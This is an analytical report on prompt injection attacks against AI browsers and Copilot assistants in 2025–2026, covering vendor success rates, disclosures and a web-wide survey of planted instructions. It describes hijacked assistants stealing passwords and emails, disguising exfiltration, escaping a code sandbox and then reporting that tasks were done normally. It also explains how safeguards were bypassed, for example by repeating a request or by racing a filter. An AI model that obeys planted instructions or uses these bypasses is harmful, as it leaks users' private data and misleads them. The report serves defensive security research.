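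| Model tested | Safeguards | Success rate | Number of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Improved safeguards | 1.4 percent | About 2,200 to 3,200 |
| Opus 4.8 | Configuration on the safety page | Under 0.08 percent | Not given |
| Opus 5 | None beyond the model's training | 3.8 percent | Not given |
| Opus 5 | Content and action classifiers | 0 percent | Not given |
| Fable 5 | Content and action classifiers | 0.3 percent | Not given |

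The rows aren't directly comparable. The success rate depends as much on the attacks as on the model's defences, and Anthropic replaced its test with one that uses stronger attacks from professional testers. In the new test, attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 16.7 percent of the time, even with the strongest safeguards available in November 2025, compared with 1.4 percent in the old test. Anthropic also changed the model's settings and its grading method, but most of the difference probably comes from the stronger attacks.

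Even a genuine 1 percent rate offers little protection against someone who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 99 percent chance of failing and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37 percent. The attacker therefore has a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. Here is the same calculation for other rates:

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success in 100 attempts |
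|---|---|
| 3.8 percent | 98 percent |
| 1 percent | 63 percent |
| 0.3 percent | 26 percent |
| 0.08 percent | 8 percent |

Real attempts aren't independent. An email that fails once may fail every time, while an attacker who learns from each failure may succeed more often than the table suggests. An attacker can also target many people once each. If 10,000 people ask their assistants to read a hostile email and the attack succeeds 1 percent of the time, about 100 of them will be victims.

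Anthropic's November test simulated a persistent attacker, who had 100 attempts in each test environment. The success rate of 1.4 percent means that between 31 and 45 attempts succeeded, but Anthropic doesn't say how these were spread across the environments. If they all came from one weak environment, most tasks were safe even from this attacker, but if they came from nearly every environment, almost no task was safe.

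The zero for Opus 5 is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. By a rough statistical rule, if *n* attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3 divided by *n*, which is 1 percent after 300 failures. Anthropic must have made at least 286 attempts against Fable 5, because a single success in fewer would round to more than the reported 0.3 percent. If it made about as many against Opus 5, the true rate there could still be around 1 percent.

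Anthropic says all the successful attacks against Fable 5 were in low-severity scenarios. The improvement from 3.8 percent to zero on Opus 5 is good evidence that the classifiers help against the attacks in the test, but weaker evidence that they help against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

### Seven browsers and the same-origin policy

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, University of Washington researchers Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) studied what an assistant could reach on a page if an injection succeeded. In late January and early February 2026, they tested the latest versions of seven products: Brave Leo, ChatGPT Atlas, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome, Edge with Copilot, Firefox's AI mode and Comet. They used their own accounts and test websites on two separate domains.

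A web page can display part of another site inside a frame. Many advertisements appear this way. The same-origin policy normally stops the page and the frame from reading each other, but an assistant may be able to read both. The researchers' attack relies on this:

1. The user opens the attacker's page, which contains a frame showing a private page from another site.
2. The user asks the assistant to summarise the page.
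3. Planted instructions make the assistant include the frame's contents in its summary and type the summary into a form on the attacker's page.
4. The form submits itself, and the attacker receives the private information.

The complete attack worked on Atlas in Agent Mode. Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet gave their assistants the access the attack needs, so it could work there too if an injection succeeded. Some products could also read passwords that the page showed as dots. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Brave, Edge and Firefox had stronger security but could do less for the user. The most restrictive products gave the model only limited information about the page, in a fixed format.

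The private site has to allow other sites to display it in a frame, and the browser has to send the user's login cookie with the request, which rules out many targets. But a hostile advertisement in a frame can also steal information from the page around it, in which case the attacker doesn't need to lure anyone to a suspicious website.

Google's design would withhold unlisted frames from the model, but Google had initially released only a simpler version. That may explain why Chrome still gave its assistant the access this attack needs.

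The researchers gave every vendor more than 60 days' notice. Brave, Google and Microsoft sent responses that the researchers call thoughtful. OpenAI rejected the report because it lacked a full end-to-end prompt injection attack, although the researchers describe their Atlas demonstration as a full proof of concept. Anthropic had not replied by the time of writing. The researchers say both that Firefox rejected the report and that it didn't reply, and they don't mention Perplexity's response, so one of the Firefox entries is probably a mistake.

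The researchers singled out Claude for Chrome as particularly risky because it can run its own code inside web pages. They received funding from Microsoft, whose browser did well in their tests, but they tested for specific kinds of access, which others can check using the published test pages.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*, built a set of tests and found that existing products often moved data between sites in ways the policy is meant to prevent, even during harmless tasks with no attacker. They then added an enforcement mechanism, SOPGuard, to the open-source browser BrowserOS. They report that it worked, added little delay and kept the assistant useful, so enforcing the policy may be more practical than one would guess from commercial products.

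### A calendar invitation opens a password vault

Perplexity and 1Password announced a partnership in September 2025 that brought the password manager into Comet. Zenity Labs, the research arm of Bargury's firm, Zenity, investigated what a hijacked assistant could do with it. The lab's *PerplexedBrowser* describes an attack that begins with a calendar invitation and needs no user action beyond an ordinary request to handle the meeting.

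The invitation opens with normal meeting details, and the attacker's instructions follow after a long stretch of blank space. The researchers had extracted Comet's standing instructions and copied features of its internal format, including a fake button and a reminder that seemed to come from the developer. They wrote part of the text in Hebrew and presented it as a story about a woman guiding her assistant, so that a filter would be less likely to recognise it as an attack.

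In one version, Comet searched the user's computer, opened sensitive files and sent their contents out in a web address. Zenity's *PerplexedBrowser* reports that this took less than a minute. Comet produced safety warnings along the way, but it detected the problem only after the data had left the computer. Google's critic and Anthropic's action classifier would at least check the action before it takes place.

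The attack on 1Password went further:

1. The user has unlocked 1Password's browser extension, which by default can stay unlocked for up to eight hours. It automatically logs the user in to 1Password's website.
2. Comet opens the site, finds an entry and reveals its password.
3. Comet opens an address on the attacker's server that contains the username and password.
4. Comet returns to the calendar and reports that it has dealt with the meeting.

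The researchers could also take over the whole account. Comet changed the account's password, with the extension filling in the old one. Because Comet was already inside the account, it could also send the attacker the user's email address and Secret Key, a long code that 1Password requires along with the password on a new device. A second login check would have stopped the takeover, but the attacker could still have stolen individual passwords.

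Zenity reported the attacks in October and November 2025, and SiliconANGLE covered them on 3 March 2026. According to Zenity, 1Password attributed the root cause to Perplexity's browser. Zenity co-founder Bargury said, "This is not a bug," and considers it an inherent weakness of AI agents. He is right about the injection itself, but the long unlocking period and automatic login were design choices that made the theft easier.

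1Password responded with two settings. One turns off automatic login to its website, and the other requires the user to approve filling in a password, using a pop-up window that the assistant can't see. Zenity Labs says turning on both would have prevented the attack. But both are off by default, so users who haven't heard of the problem are most at risk.

Perplexity improved its injection detection and made Comet stricter about asking for confirmation. Users can also block the agent from 1Password's website, but they have to do this themselves.

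### Fixed rules that leave a way round

To prevent the theft of local files, Perplexity changed Comet's code so that its agent can no longer use addresses that begin with `file://`, which browsers use to open files on the computer. This protection is on by default. The Decoder reports that Zenity praised the approach because it doesn't leave the decision to the model.

Zenity then found that the agent could still reach a file if the address began with `view-source:`, a prefix that makes browsers show the code behind a page. Perplexity fixed this in February 2026, but Zenity's *PleaseFix Vulnerabilities* reports that another variation in the address later got past the block. EchoLeak had bypassed Microsoft's link filter in a similar way. It might be safer to let the agent open only approved kinds of address.

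Zenity also describes successful attacks on Chrome, Edge, Atlas and Claude's extension. It says it reported them to the vendors, but its overview doesn't say whether all of them have been fixed or how often they worked. The failures include these:

| Product | Protection | How it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude in Chrome | Asking the user before acting | It didn't cover one of the assistant's tools |
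| Atlas | Stopping the agent at the checkout | It didn't cover an order placed by another company's assistant |
| Chrome and Edge | Blocking pages hosted on the user's own computer | The agents could still reach those pages |

The attack on Claude began with an email and a request to summarise the inbox. The researchers stole Gmail data, shared the victim's entire Google Drive and took over accounts including Slack. Zenity Labs' *Claude in Chrome* explains that one of Claude's tools didn't require the user's approval for the site it acted on, so harmful actions could bypass the approval step.

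Another flaw in Claude's extension was easier to fix because it didn't depend on the model's judgement. Koi found that any website could use a vulnerable component made by Arkose Labs to send the extension a prompt without the victim seeing anything. Koi reported the flaw on 26 December 2025, and on 15 January Anthropic made the extension reject prompts from any site except `https://claude.ai`. Koi repeated the attack three days later, and it failed.

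### A game that ends with stolen credentials

In June 2026, LayerX described an attack that disguised dangerous actions as part of a game. The firm named it BioShocking, after the video game *BioShock*, whose main character believes in a false reality and obeys a hidden command. The user opens a hostile page and asks the assistant to solve its puzzle, which first rewards wrong answers such as 2 + 2 = 5. The final task leads the assistant to the user's GitHub account, where it copies login credentials and submits them as an answer.

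LayerX tried a credential-theft attack on five AI browsers and Claude's extension, and all six handed over the credentials. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* that none flagged the theft as a violation of its rules. LayerX used a harmless test file and doesn't say how many times it ran each test.

LayerX thinks the assistants stopped applying their safety rules because they accepted the game's false reality. That is plausible, but the test doesn't prove it. The user had asked the assistant to win, so copying a code could have seemed like an ordinary step towards winning. LayerX could have separated the two explanations by running the same final task without the wrong answers. It also claims the technique can make an AI browser carry out any command, but it only demonstrated copying credentials.

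The vendors' responses, as LayerX listed them in June 2026, were as follows:

| Product | Vendor | Date of report | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas | OpenAI | 30 October 2025 | Fixed |
| Comet | Perplexity | 20 October 2025 | Closed the report without a fix |
| Fellou | Fellou | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Genspark Browser | Genspark | 30 October 2025 | None |
| Sigma Browser | Sigmabrowser | 30 October 2025 | None |
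| Claude extension | Anthropic | 26 January 2026 | Attempted a fix, which failed |

According to LayerX, five of the six products were still vulnerable in June 2026, about five to eight months after it reported the problem to their vendors. Horne (2026) gave the same account of the vendors' responses on 30 June in *AI browsers were tricked into revealing passwords with a shockingly simple approach*. LayerX doesn't explain how OpenAI fixed Atlas or why Anthropic's attempted fix failed.

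Anthropic later reported the zero success rate for Opus 5 with its new classifiers, but its announcement doesn't mention BioShocking. The classifier that compares actions with the user's request might stop the attack, since solving a puzzle doesn't normally require opening a private GitHub repository. Or it might treat opening the repository as part of the game, as the assistants did.

LayerX recommends that browsers ask users before reading anything from a logged-in account and let them limit what the assistant can do during a task. Such a limit could work even if the assistant accepted every rule of the game. If the user had restricted it to the puzzle's website, the browser would have refused to open GitHub.

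## Microsoft Copilot in 2026: five new ways out

Microsoft fixed EchoLeak in May 2025 and the flaw behind Adam Logue's fake login button that September. In 2026, three security firms disclosed five more attacks that took data out of Microsoft's Copilot assistants. All five were demonstrations, with no victims named in the published accounts.

The attacks affected two products that are easy to confuse. Copilot Personal, the consumer assistant, can read a person's Gmail, calendar or files if they connect those accounts. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the office assistant that EchoLeak attacked, can search whatever an employee has permission to read.

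| Attack | Product | How the instructions got in | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reprompt | Copilot Personal | A link | 13 January |
| ChatMate | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An uploaded document | April |
| SearchLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | A link | By 4 June |
| CoSnitch | Copilot Personal | A link or a web page | 18 August |
| ReLeak | Microsoft 365 Copilot | An email | 17 September to 15 November |

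### Reprompt and the question inside a link

Many websites accept a question as part of a web address. Here is an address for an invented search engine:

`https://search.example/?q=trains+to+Oslo`

The part after the question mark holds parameters, which are named values the browser passes to the site. This one is called `q`, for "query". When someone opens the link, the site searches for trains to Oslo as if they had typed the words. A stranger who sends such a link can't do much harm, because the search engine only shows results.

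Copilot accepts questions in the same way, but it can also search the user's data and contact other servers. If the parameter contains a command to find a private email and send it somewhere, Copilot may carry out the command using the user's access. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) calls this parameter-to-prompt injection. CometJacking, the 2025 attack on Perplexity's browser, used the same method.

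For an attacker, this has two advantages over planting text in an email. The link leads to a real Microsoft address, so filters that look for suspicious websites let it through. The instructions also reach the model as if the user had typed them, so a defence like Spotlighting, which marks material from outside, does not mark them. But the victim has to open the link.

Dolev Taler, a researcher at the data security firm Varonis, used such a link against Copilot Personal in an attack called Reprompt. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) describes the attack as getting past the guardrails "just by asking twice". Copilot's safeguard against sending out private data checked only the first request. The link told Copilot to do everything twice, and the second request went through.

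This kind of gap is easy to leave by accident, because a tester who tries each forbidden request only once will see Copilot refuse and conclude that the safeguard works.

Varonis reported Reprompt on 31 August 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on 13 January 2026, nineteen weeks later. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* also dates the report to August and the fix to January. Later in 2026, Varonis disclosed two more attacks that used the same kind of link.

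### ChatMate and the escape from the sandbox

The ChatMate attack started with a document and let the attacker hold a live conversation with the victim's Copilot. Ori Lahav and Dan Avraham of Rubrik Zero Labs, a data security company's research group, developed it after looking into how Copilot runs code.

Copilot writes and runs small programs in Python, a programming language, when a question needs computation, such as adding up a column of sales figures. Microsoft runs these programs in a sandbox, which should isolate them from everything else. If planted text makes Copilot run an attacker's program, that program runs inside Microsoft's service, and the sandbox has to contain it.

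The sandbox failed because of a path traversal flaw (CVE-2026-32193). In a file path, two dots mean "go up one folder", so `reports/../private` leads out of the reports folder and into the private folder next to it. If software doesn't check for the dots, a program can use them to reach files outside the area it is supposed to stay in.

The flaw was one of five steps. An announcement of the researchers' conference talk, which Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-47061* (2026) reproduces, lists them without saying exactly how each worked. The right-hand column gives their usual meaning:

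| Step | What it usually means |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Planted text makes the assistant act for the attacker |
| Privilege escalation | A program gains more rights than it started with |
| Path traversal | A program reaches files outside its permitted area |
| Injection into a `.toml` file | An attacker changes a program's settings |
| LD_PRELOAD | A Linux program loads the attacker's code when it starts |

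Lahav explained at a briefing in Tokyo in November that the sandbox couldn't connect to the internet but the machine it ran on could, according to Head Topics' *RubrikがMicrosoft 365 Copilotの脆弱性と攻撃手法ChatMateを公開、リモートプロンプト実行によりサンドボックスから脱出*. He thinks AI sandboxes are in principle no different from older kinds, and that this one failed because it exposed more to the program inside than the job required.

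In a demonstration of about 35 seconds, the victim uploads an ordinary-looking document to Copilot. The attacker then types requests on another screen, such as asking for a summary of private meetings or for every document that contains a password, and the victim's Copilot answers them. The victim sees only a harmless reply about the document.

Rubrik calls this "remote prompt execution" and says ChatMate is the first publicly documented case. The most similar earlier attack was probably ZombieAgent, which made ChatGPT look up an email from the attacker before every answer. ChatMate gave the attacker much more control, because the attacker could read one answer and use it to choose the next question. The EchoLeak attacker had to decide in advance what Copilot should look for. ChatMate still required the victim to upload the attacker's file, so sending an email was not enough.

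Rubrik reported the flaw in February 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing its servers in April. Callahan, writing for the news site Forkast, dates the patch to June. Positive Technologies' entry for the flaw is dated 5 June, so Microsoft probably finished the fix in April and published the CVE in June.

Microsoft paid the researchers $48,000, six times the top award for "inference manipulation" on its Copilot bounty page. Logue had received nothing in 2025. A sandbox escape is a familiar kind of flaw with a clear fix, which may be why Microsoft paid so much for it. In *Phantom Keystrokes*, Rubrik's explanation for business readers, Fiehler (2026) stresses that such an attack would be hard to notice because the assistant keeps answering its user normally.

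### SearchLeak and the image that loaded too early

Taler also tried a Reprompt-style link on Microsoft 365 Copilot's search page, which finds emails, meetings and files across a company. As soon as the victim opened the link, the page ran the instructions in it. Varonis was surprised, because Microsoft was supposed to have put extra guardrails on its business products.

To get data out, Taler needed Copilot to display an image, and had to get past two safeguards to do it. One was a filter that put Copilot's answers inside a code block, so the browser would show any HTML in them as plain text instead of using it to load an image.

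But the filter ran only when the answer was complete, and Copilot displays its answers bit by bit while the model is still writing. Suppose Tom, the finance employee from the EchoLeak example, has just received an email titled "Your security code 482913":

1. Tom clicks the attacker's link, which opens Copilot's search page.
2. Copilot follows the instructions in the link. It finds the newest email and starts an answer that contains an image, with the email's title in the image's address.
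3. Tom's browser reads the unfinished answer and requests the image at once.
4. Copilot finishes writing, and the filter turns the image into harmless text. By now the title has left Tom's browser.

Microsoft's filter worked as designed but always acted a moment too late. Programmers call this a race condition, in which the outcome depends on which of two events happens first.

The other safeguard, the page's content security policy (CSP), allowed images from every address ending in bing.com, because Bing is Microsoft's own search engine. Bing lets people search by image using a picture's web address, which its server fetches to analyse the picture. Taler's image address therefore pointed to Bing and told it to fetch an address on the attacker's server, with the email's title included in that address. Tom's browser contacted Bing, Bing contacted the attacker's server, and the title appeared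 in the attacker's log.

Teams had relayed the data in the same way in EchoLeak. This type of flaw is called server-side request forgery, and Varonis notes that it is more than a decade old.

The published attack extracts an email's subject line. Varonis says it could also have reached the text of emails, calendar entries and company files. That is plausible, since Copilot's search covers all of them. But a web address can hold only a limited amount of text, so a long document would have been awkward to steal. The subject line may be enough for a thief, because services often put login codes in it.

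Varonis recommends sanitising an answer before the browser displays any of it, and checking whether each server a CSP allows will fetch addresses that strangers supply. It doesn't say which of the three weaknesses Microsoft fixed, which matters because Bing was being used as a relay again within months.

Varonis hasn't said when it reported the flaw to Microsoft. OpenCVE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) shows that the CVE number was reserved on 30 April, so Microsoft presumably knew by then. Microsoft disclosed the flaw, already fixed, on 4 June, and Varonis described it on 15 June.

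### One click, two scores

Microsoft's *CVE-2026-42824* rates SearchLeak as critical on the company's own scale but gives it a CVSS score, which is calculated with a formula, of only 6.5, or medium.

Other sites show a score of 7.5. The formula's inputs differ on a single point, as a comparison of OpenCVE's entry with STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) makes clear:

| Input | Score of 6.5 | Score of 7.5 |
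|---|---|---|
| Action by the victim | Required | None |
| Access over the network | Yes | Yes |
| Difficulty | Low | Low |
| Loss of confidentiality | High | High |
| Loss of integrity | None | None |

So the extra point comes entirely from rating the attack as needing no action by the victim. Varonis says the victim has to click a link, which makes 6.5 the better score.

Some reports attributed the 7.5 to the US National Vulnerability Database. The Next Web disputes this, saying the database and Microsoft both gave 6.5, with identical inputs. It may have looked at an older version of the record. CVEFeed's *CVE-2026-42824* (2026) shows 7.5 for an entry last changed on 8 June, four days after publication. STAR Labs' page also seems to combine two versions. Next to the 7.5 it lists a score of 5.7, adjusted because a fix exists. The formula gives 5.7 only if the starting score is 6.5. Somebody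 probably raised the score after publication, but it isn't clear who or why.

### CoSnitch: a link that runs itself, and planted memories

CoSnitch was another Varonis attack on Copilot Personal. Normally, a question in a link only filled in the text box, and the user had to press Enter to send it, which gave them a chance to read it first. This is a sensible safeguard, and it doesn't require a model to detect an attack.

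Varonis researchers learned from Copilot about an undocumented setting that sent the question automatically. They asked how a link could run a question without the user's involvement, and Copilot replied that this was impossible and explained why. They turned each explanation into another question about how the page handled links. Copilot eventually named the setting while explaining that Microsoft had disabled it. When the researchers added it to a link, the question ran as soon as the page opened.

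Varonis calls this "meta-hacking". A model can easily invent technical details, so the researchers had reliable evidence only once they tried the link and it worked.

The rest of the attack used functions that Copilot was meant to have:

1. The victim clicks a link to the real Copilot website, where they are logged in.
2. Copilot runs the attacker's question, which tells it to search a connected account such as Gmail.
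3. Copilot adds what it finds to an address on the attacker's server. It can encode the data in Base64 first, which makes passwords harder for a filter to spot.
4. The question asks Copilot to summarise the page at that address. Copilot requests the page, and the attacker reads the data in the server's log.

Closing the tab straight after it opened didn't stop the attack. In tests, Varonis had Copilot send an email sender's address to an outside server and retrieve an email containing a readable password. The victim's browser never contacted the attacker's server, because Copilot fetched the page itself, as ChatGPT had done in ShadowLeak. OpenAI's later rule, which lets ChatGPT automatically open only web addresses already known to be public, would probably have blocked step 4.

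Varonis found a second attack that didn't need the special link. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a hostile web page, hidden text on the page could store instructions in Copilot's memory, which Copilot uses in every later conversation, while the user got a normal summary. In one example, the planted memory led Copilot to describe a known software flaw as harmless, which could persuade an administrator not to install an urgent update.

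A planted memory remains after the user changes their password, logs out or sets up the device again. Varonis writes that it persists "forever", but users can delete it in Copilot's settings if they think to look there. Varonis doesn't say whether Microsoft's fix also removed memories already planted.

Accounts differ about which products CoSnitch affected, but the evidence supports only Copilot Personal. OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* also lists Microsoft 365 Copilot, but an AI system wrote that summary. Varonis names only Copilot Personal, and every link in its demonstration leads to the consumer site. Its repeated warnings about data from "enterprises" could suggest that the office product was affected too. An employee could connect a work account to the consumer assistant, but Varonis shows no attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot. TechRadar's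 *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot*, which reports Microsoft's CVE number (CVE-2026-24301) and its severity score of 8.8, doesn't mention the office product either.

Varonis told Microsoft about CoSnitch in December 2025, before Microsoft had fixed Reprompt. Microsoft released a fix for CoSnitch on 18 August 2026, about eight months after the report, which was longer than it had taken to fix EchoLeak. Varonis had seen no sign that attackers used the flaw.

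### ReLeak and the unopened email

Earlier attacks on Copilot in 2026 needed the victim to click a link, upload a file or ask about a hostile page. ReLeak, like EchoLeak, needed only an email that the victim never opened. The same research group, now called Cato AI Labs, found both. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents three separate ways to extract data. Vitaly Simonovich had also discovered HashJack.

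The group directed AI agents to search for the flaws. The agents wrote test prompts, studied Copilot's refusals and adjusted the next attempt, according to *Письмо даже не нужно открывать* (Antipov, 2026). None of the accounts includes the number of attempts or the success rate of the finished attacks. But if agents can do most of the searching, an attacker can keep trying after many failures.

All three attacks begin when an outsider emails an employee. Later the employee asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot fetches the email along with other material. It then follows the email's instructions, looks up confidential information that the employee is allowed to see and sends it out.

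Microsoft's injection classifier let the emails through. Punto Informatico's *ReLeak* explains that Copilot wouldn't carry out direct commands but could be fooled by instructions that resembled legitimate requests. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that the researchers phrased their instructions as business requirements.

This wording is as hard to filter as EchoLeak's was. A supplier may write that every order must carry a project number, and an employee who asks Copilot to draft an order would want it to include one. The classifier would have to determine whether the sender has the right to impose the requirement, which depends on the company's business, not the wording.

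#### An image sent through Bing

In the first attack, Copilot put confidential information into the address of a Markdown image. The employee's browser loaded the image automatically, and Bing passed the information to the attacker's server.

SearchLeak had used Bing as a relay in the same way, but it needed a click to start. Microsoft published its SearchLeak fix on 4 June, and Cato began reporting ReLeak on 29 July. So either Microsoft left Bing's forwarding in place when it fixed SearchLeak, or Bing had another address that did the same thing. Antipov calls the two channels similar but doesn't say whether they used the same address.

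#### A link inside a saved file

In the second attack, Copilot put the stolen data in a link and saved the link in a new file on OneDrive or SharePoint, Microsoft's document storage services. Such services often open new files automatically, for example to make them searchable or create a preview. Something in Microsoft's background processing opened the link, which sent the data to the attacker's server.

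This happened one to eight minutes after the conversation ended, whether or not the employee opened the file. The researchers got it to work with Word, Excel, PowerPoint and PDF files.

Microsoft's defences for the chat window didn't help here. A CSP couldn't block the request because no browser was involved. A filter that removes links from Copilot's answers would miss a link in a file. An employee who noticed something odd couldn't have stopped the leak by closing the chat, because Microsoft's servers sent the data afterwards.

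#### Code that reached the internet

In the third attack, Copilot ran Python code that sent the data directly to the attacker's server. Microsoft guarantees in its documentation that the code sandbox has no network traffic in either direction, but the researchers bypassed the restrictions.

ChatMate had also started in Copilot's code sandbox and ended with an outside connection. Microsoft finished fixing that flaw in April, three or four months before Cato's report. The accounts of ReLeak don't explain how its code reached the network, so it could have used an unrelated gap. Agents that companies build with Microsoft's Agent Builder and Copilot Studio can use the same code interpreter, but Antipov notes that nobody has confirmed the flaw in them.

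| Way out | What contacted the attacker's server | CVE | Fixed in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | Bing's server | CVE-2026-124115 | 15 November |
| Saved file | Microsoft's background processing | CVE-2026-124132 | 11 November |
| Code | A program in the sandbox | CVE-2026-78501 | 17 September |

An attacker could have used any of these alone. Cato also suggests that an attacker could combine them in case one failed, but Infosecurity Magazine notes that Cato didn't demonstrate this.

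Only the sandbox flaw had a full public record when Cato published its findings on 3 December. Microsoft first scored the flaw's severity at 7.4 and later raised it to 8.6. For a flaw that exposes a lot of data and reaches beyond the affected component, the standard formula gives these two scores if the victim's involvement changes from "required" to "none". Microsoft may therefore have first assumed that the victim had to do something and later accepted that they didn't, but this is a guess, because other inputs can give the same scores.

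### EchoLeak and ReLeak side by side

| | EchoLeak (2025) | ReLeak (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| How the text arrived | Email from an outsider | Email from an outsider |
| What the victim did | Asked Copilot an ordinary question | Asked Copilot an ordinary question |
| Wording | A request to the human recipient | A business requirement |
| Injection classifier | Failed | Failed |
| Data at risk | Whatever Copilot had already fetched | Whatever Copilot could be made to fetch |
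| Ways out without a click | An image, through Teams or SharePoint | An image through Bing, a saved file, or code |
| When the data left | When the browser loaded the image | Up to eight minutes after the chat, with a saved file |
| Time to repair | About five months | Four to sixteen weeks |

The first four rows have hardly changed. Copilot still combined strangers' emails with a company's private data, and a politely worded email still got past the classifier.

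The data at risk seems to have grown. According to Ravia, the EchoLeak email could leak only what was already in Copilot's input. The ReLeak emails made Copilot search for confidential information, as Rehberger's had in 2024.

There were also more ways for data to leak, partly because Copilot had become more useful. Once it could create files, for example, it could hide a link in one. Two of the three new routes used functions that EchoLeak hadn't, and neither needed the chat window to display anything.

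Microsoft made its repairs faster in 2026 than it had for EchoLeak, which took five months. Cato sent its reports between 29 July and 20 August, so Microsoft took four to seven weeks to fix the sandbox and twelve to sixteen weeks to fix the other two. This comparison makes the improvement look slightly larger than it was, because the EchoLeak work included a second round of repairs after new problems appeared.

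### Has Microsoft made "too little progress"?

Cato concluded that "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Microsoft doesn't seem to have answered the criticism publicly. Its closest reply is an advisory saying that customers don't need to do anything because Microsoft made the repairs on its own servers (Faisal, 2026, *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*). The introduction to Faisal's article also attributes to Microsoft a statement that no customers were affected, but the body attributes it to Cato, which said only that it knew of none.

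Microsoft could point out that in July 2025 it acknowledged that some injections would always get through, and said it designed its products so that a successful one would do no harm. By that standard, the classifier's failure isn't damning on its own. It would also be unfair to expect Microsoft to have solved in a year a problem that nobody else has solved.

ReLeak did well against the other half of Microsoft's promise, which was that fixed rules would block known ways of leaking data and that the company looked for variants of each reported flaw. Bing forwarded data to an outside server within months of SearchLeak, and code in the sandbox reached the internet within months of ChatMate. To prevent these, Microsoft needed to find every server on the CSP's list that would fetch an address supplied by a stranger, and to cut off the sandbox's network connection at every level. Neither fix required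 a better language model.

An unrelated case from the same summer supports Cato's view. In July, the researcher Håkon Måløy disclosed that instructions in one document could make Copilot for Word alter a new document and copy the instructions into it. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Copilot for Word Can Copy Hidden Prompts Into New Documents* (2026) reports that Microsoft had confirmed the behaviour in March and tried to fix it, first by blocking the wording Måløy had submitted and then by moving Copilot to a newer model, GPT-5.5. Måløy got the attack working again with different wording on GPT-5.6, and it still worked when he published, 144 days after his report.

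This attack changes documents but doesn't steal anything, and it works only if the user starts a draft that includes the hostile file. But it suggests that ReLeak wasn't a lucky find by one team. Måløy also has no obvious product to sell, whereas Cato sells protection for AI assistants and benefits when Microsoft's looks weak.

Five disclosures in a year don't prove that Copilot became easier to attack, because more people were looking for flaws and Cato had AI agents to help. Outsiders also can't see how many attacks Microsoft's defences stopped. Perhaps Cato's agents failed thousands of times before they found three ways through, which would suggest the defences had improved since 2025. Neither Cato nor Microsoft has published figures that would settle this.

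Cato's judgement seems fair, mainly because of Bing and the sandbox. Microsoft blocked individual attacks, sometimes quickly, but left similar routes open in the same places.

A rule that an outsider's email must not direct the use of internal files could have stopped all three ReLeak attacks. Microsoft's FIDES research project could enforce this kind of rule. Copilot would have refused to look up the confidential information, so the number of ways to send it out wouldn't have mattered. None of the accounts of ReLeak mentions Microsoft adopting such a rule, and employees would lose some useful functions if it did. The rule also wouldn't have stopped Reprompt, SearchLeak or the CoSnitch link, because Copilot received those instructions as the user's own question. To stop those, Copilot would have to show the user any question that arrives in a link and wait for them to send it, with no hidden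 setting that skips the wait.

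## What attackers have been seen doing

ReLeak was a demonstration, although the headline on Fadilpašić's article calls it a "campaign" by "hackers". Headlines like this make it hard to tell how much criminals use these methods. In 2026 several teams tried to find out by searching web pages and emails for planted instructions. They found thousands, but most were jokes, advertising or attempts to keep AI systems away.

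### A search of 1.2 billion web addresses

The largest count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, April 2026), which searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. This covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (server names such as `www.example.com`). The study also included pages from Censys and Shodan, two services that find servers by scanning internet addresses.

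The researchers searched for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, such as variations on "ignore previous instructions", because running an AI detector on every page would have cost too much. They got 31,206 matches, many of them in tutorials or news articles about prompt injection. They grouped similar matches, inspected them by hand and kept 15,387 as real instructions to AI systems.

In Common Crawl, these instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Site operators had put 81 percent of them on their own sites. Only 220 were in comments and other text written by users. Brave's demonstration attack reached Comet through this kind of text.

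The researchers sorted all 15,387 by aim. Some had more than one, so the numbers add up to more than the total:

| Aim | Instructions | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it write nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop it reusing personal information or copyrighted text | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal that a visitor is an AI system | 3,096 | 245 |
| Replace its task, for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
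| Promote a product, source or job candidate | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

Nine of the 13 attempts to steal data targeted the AI system's standing instructions, and the other four targeted other secrets. The most common instruction overall was to produce random numbers.

These figures are minimums. The search could miss unfamiliar wording, other languages and text inside images. It would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which read like an ordinary request to a colleague. Common Crawl also contains no private emails, and an attacker can set up a website to show hostile text only to AI agents, as Ayush Paul did with Claude. The search probably missed more thieves than pranksters, because thieves have more reason to avoid detection.

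### How often the models obeyed

Khodayari and colleagues then took 100 of the planted instructions and asked 13 models to summarise the pages containing them. They gave each model every page in four forms, for a total of 5,200 tests, and checked the answers by hand.

| Form of the page | Model obeyed | Test ended in an error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 3.9 percent | 0.7 percent |
| Structured snapshot of the displayed page | 1.1 percent | 3.5 percent |
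| HTML code | 1.1 percent | 20.3 percent |
| Server's full reply | 0.2 percent | 25.8 percent |

Attacks worked best when the model received plain text, because it removes the signs that an instruction was hidden, such as HTML styling that makes a paragraph white on white. But the HTML and the full reply were often too long for the smaller models, so some of the apparent resistance came from models that produced no usable answer.

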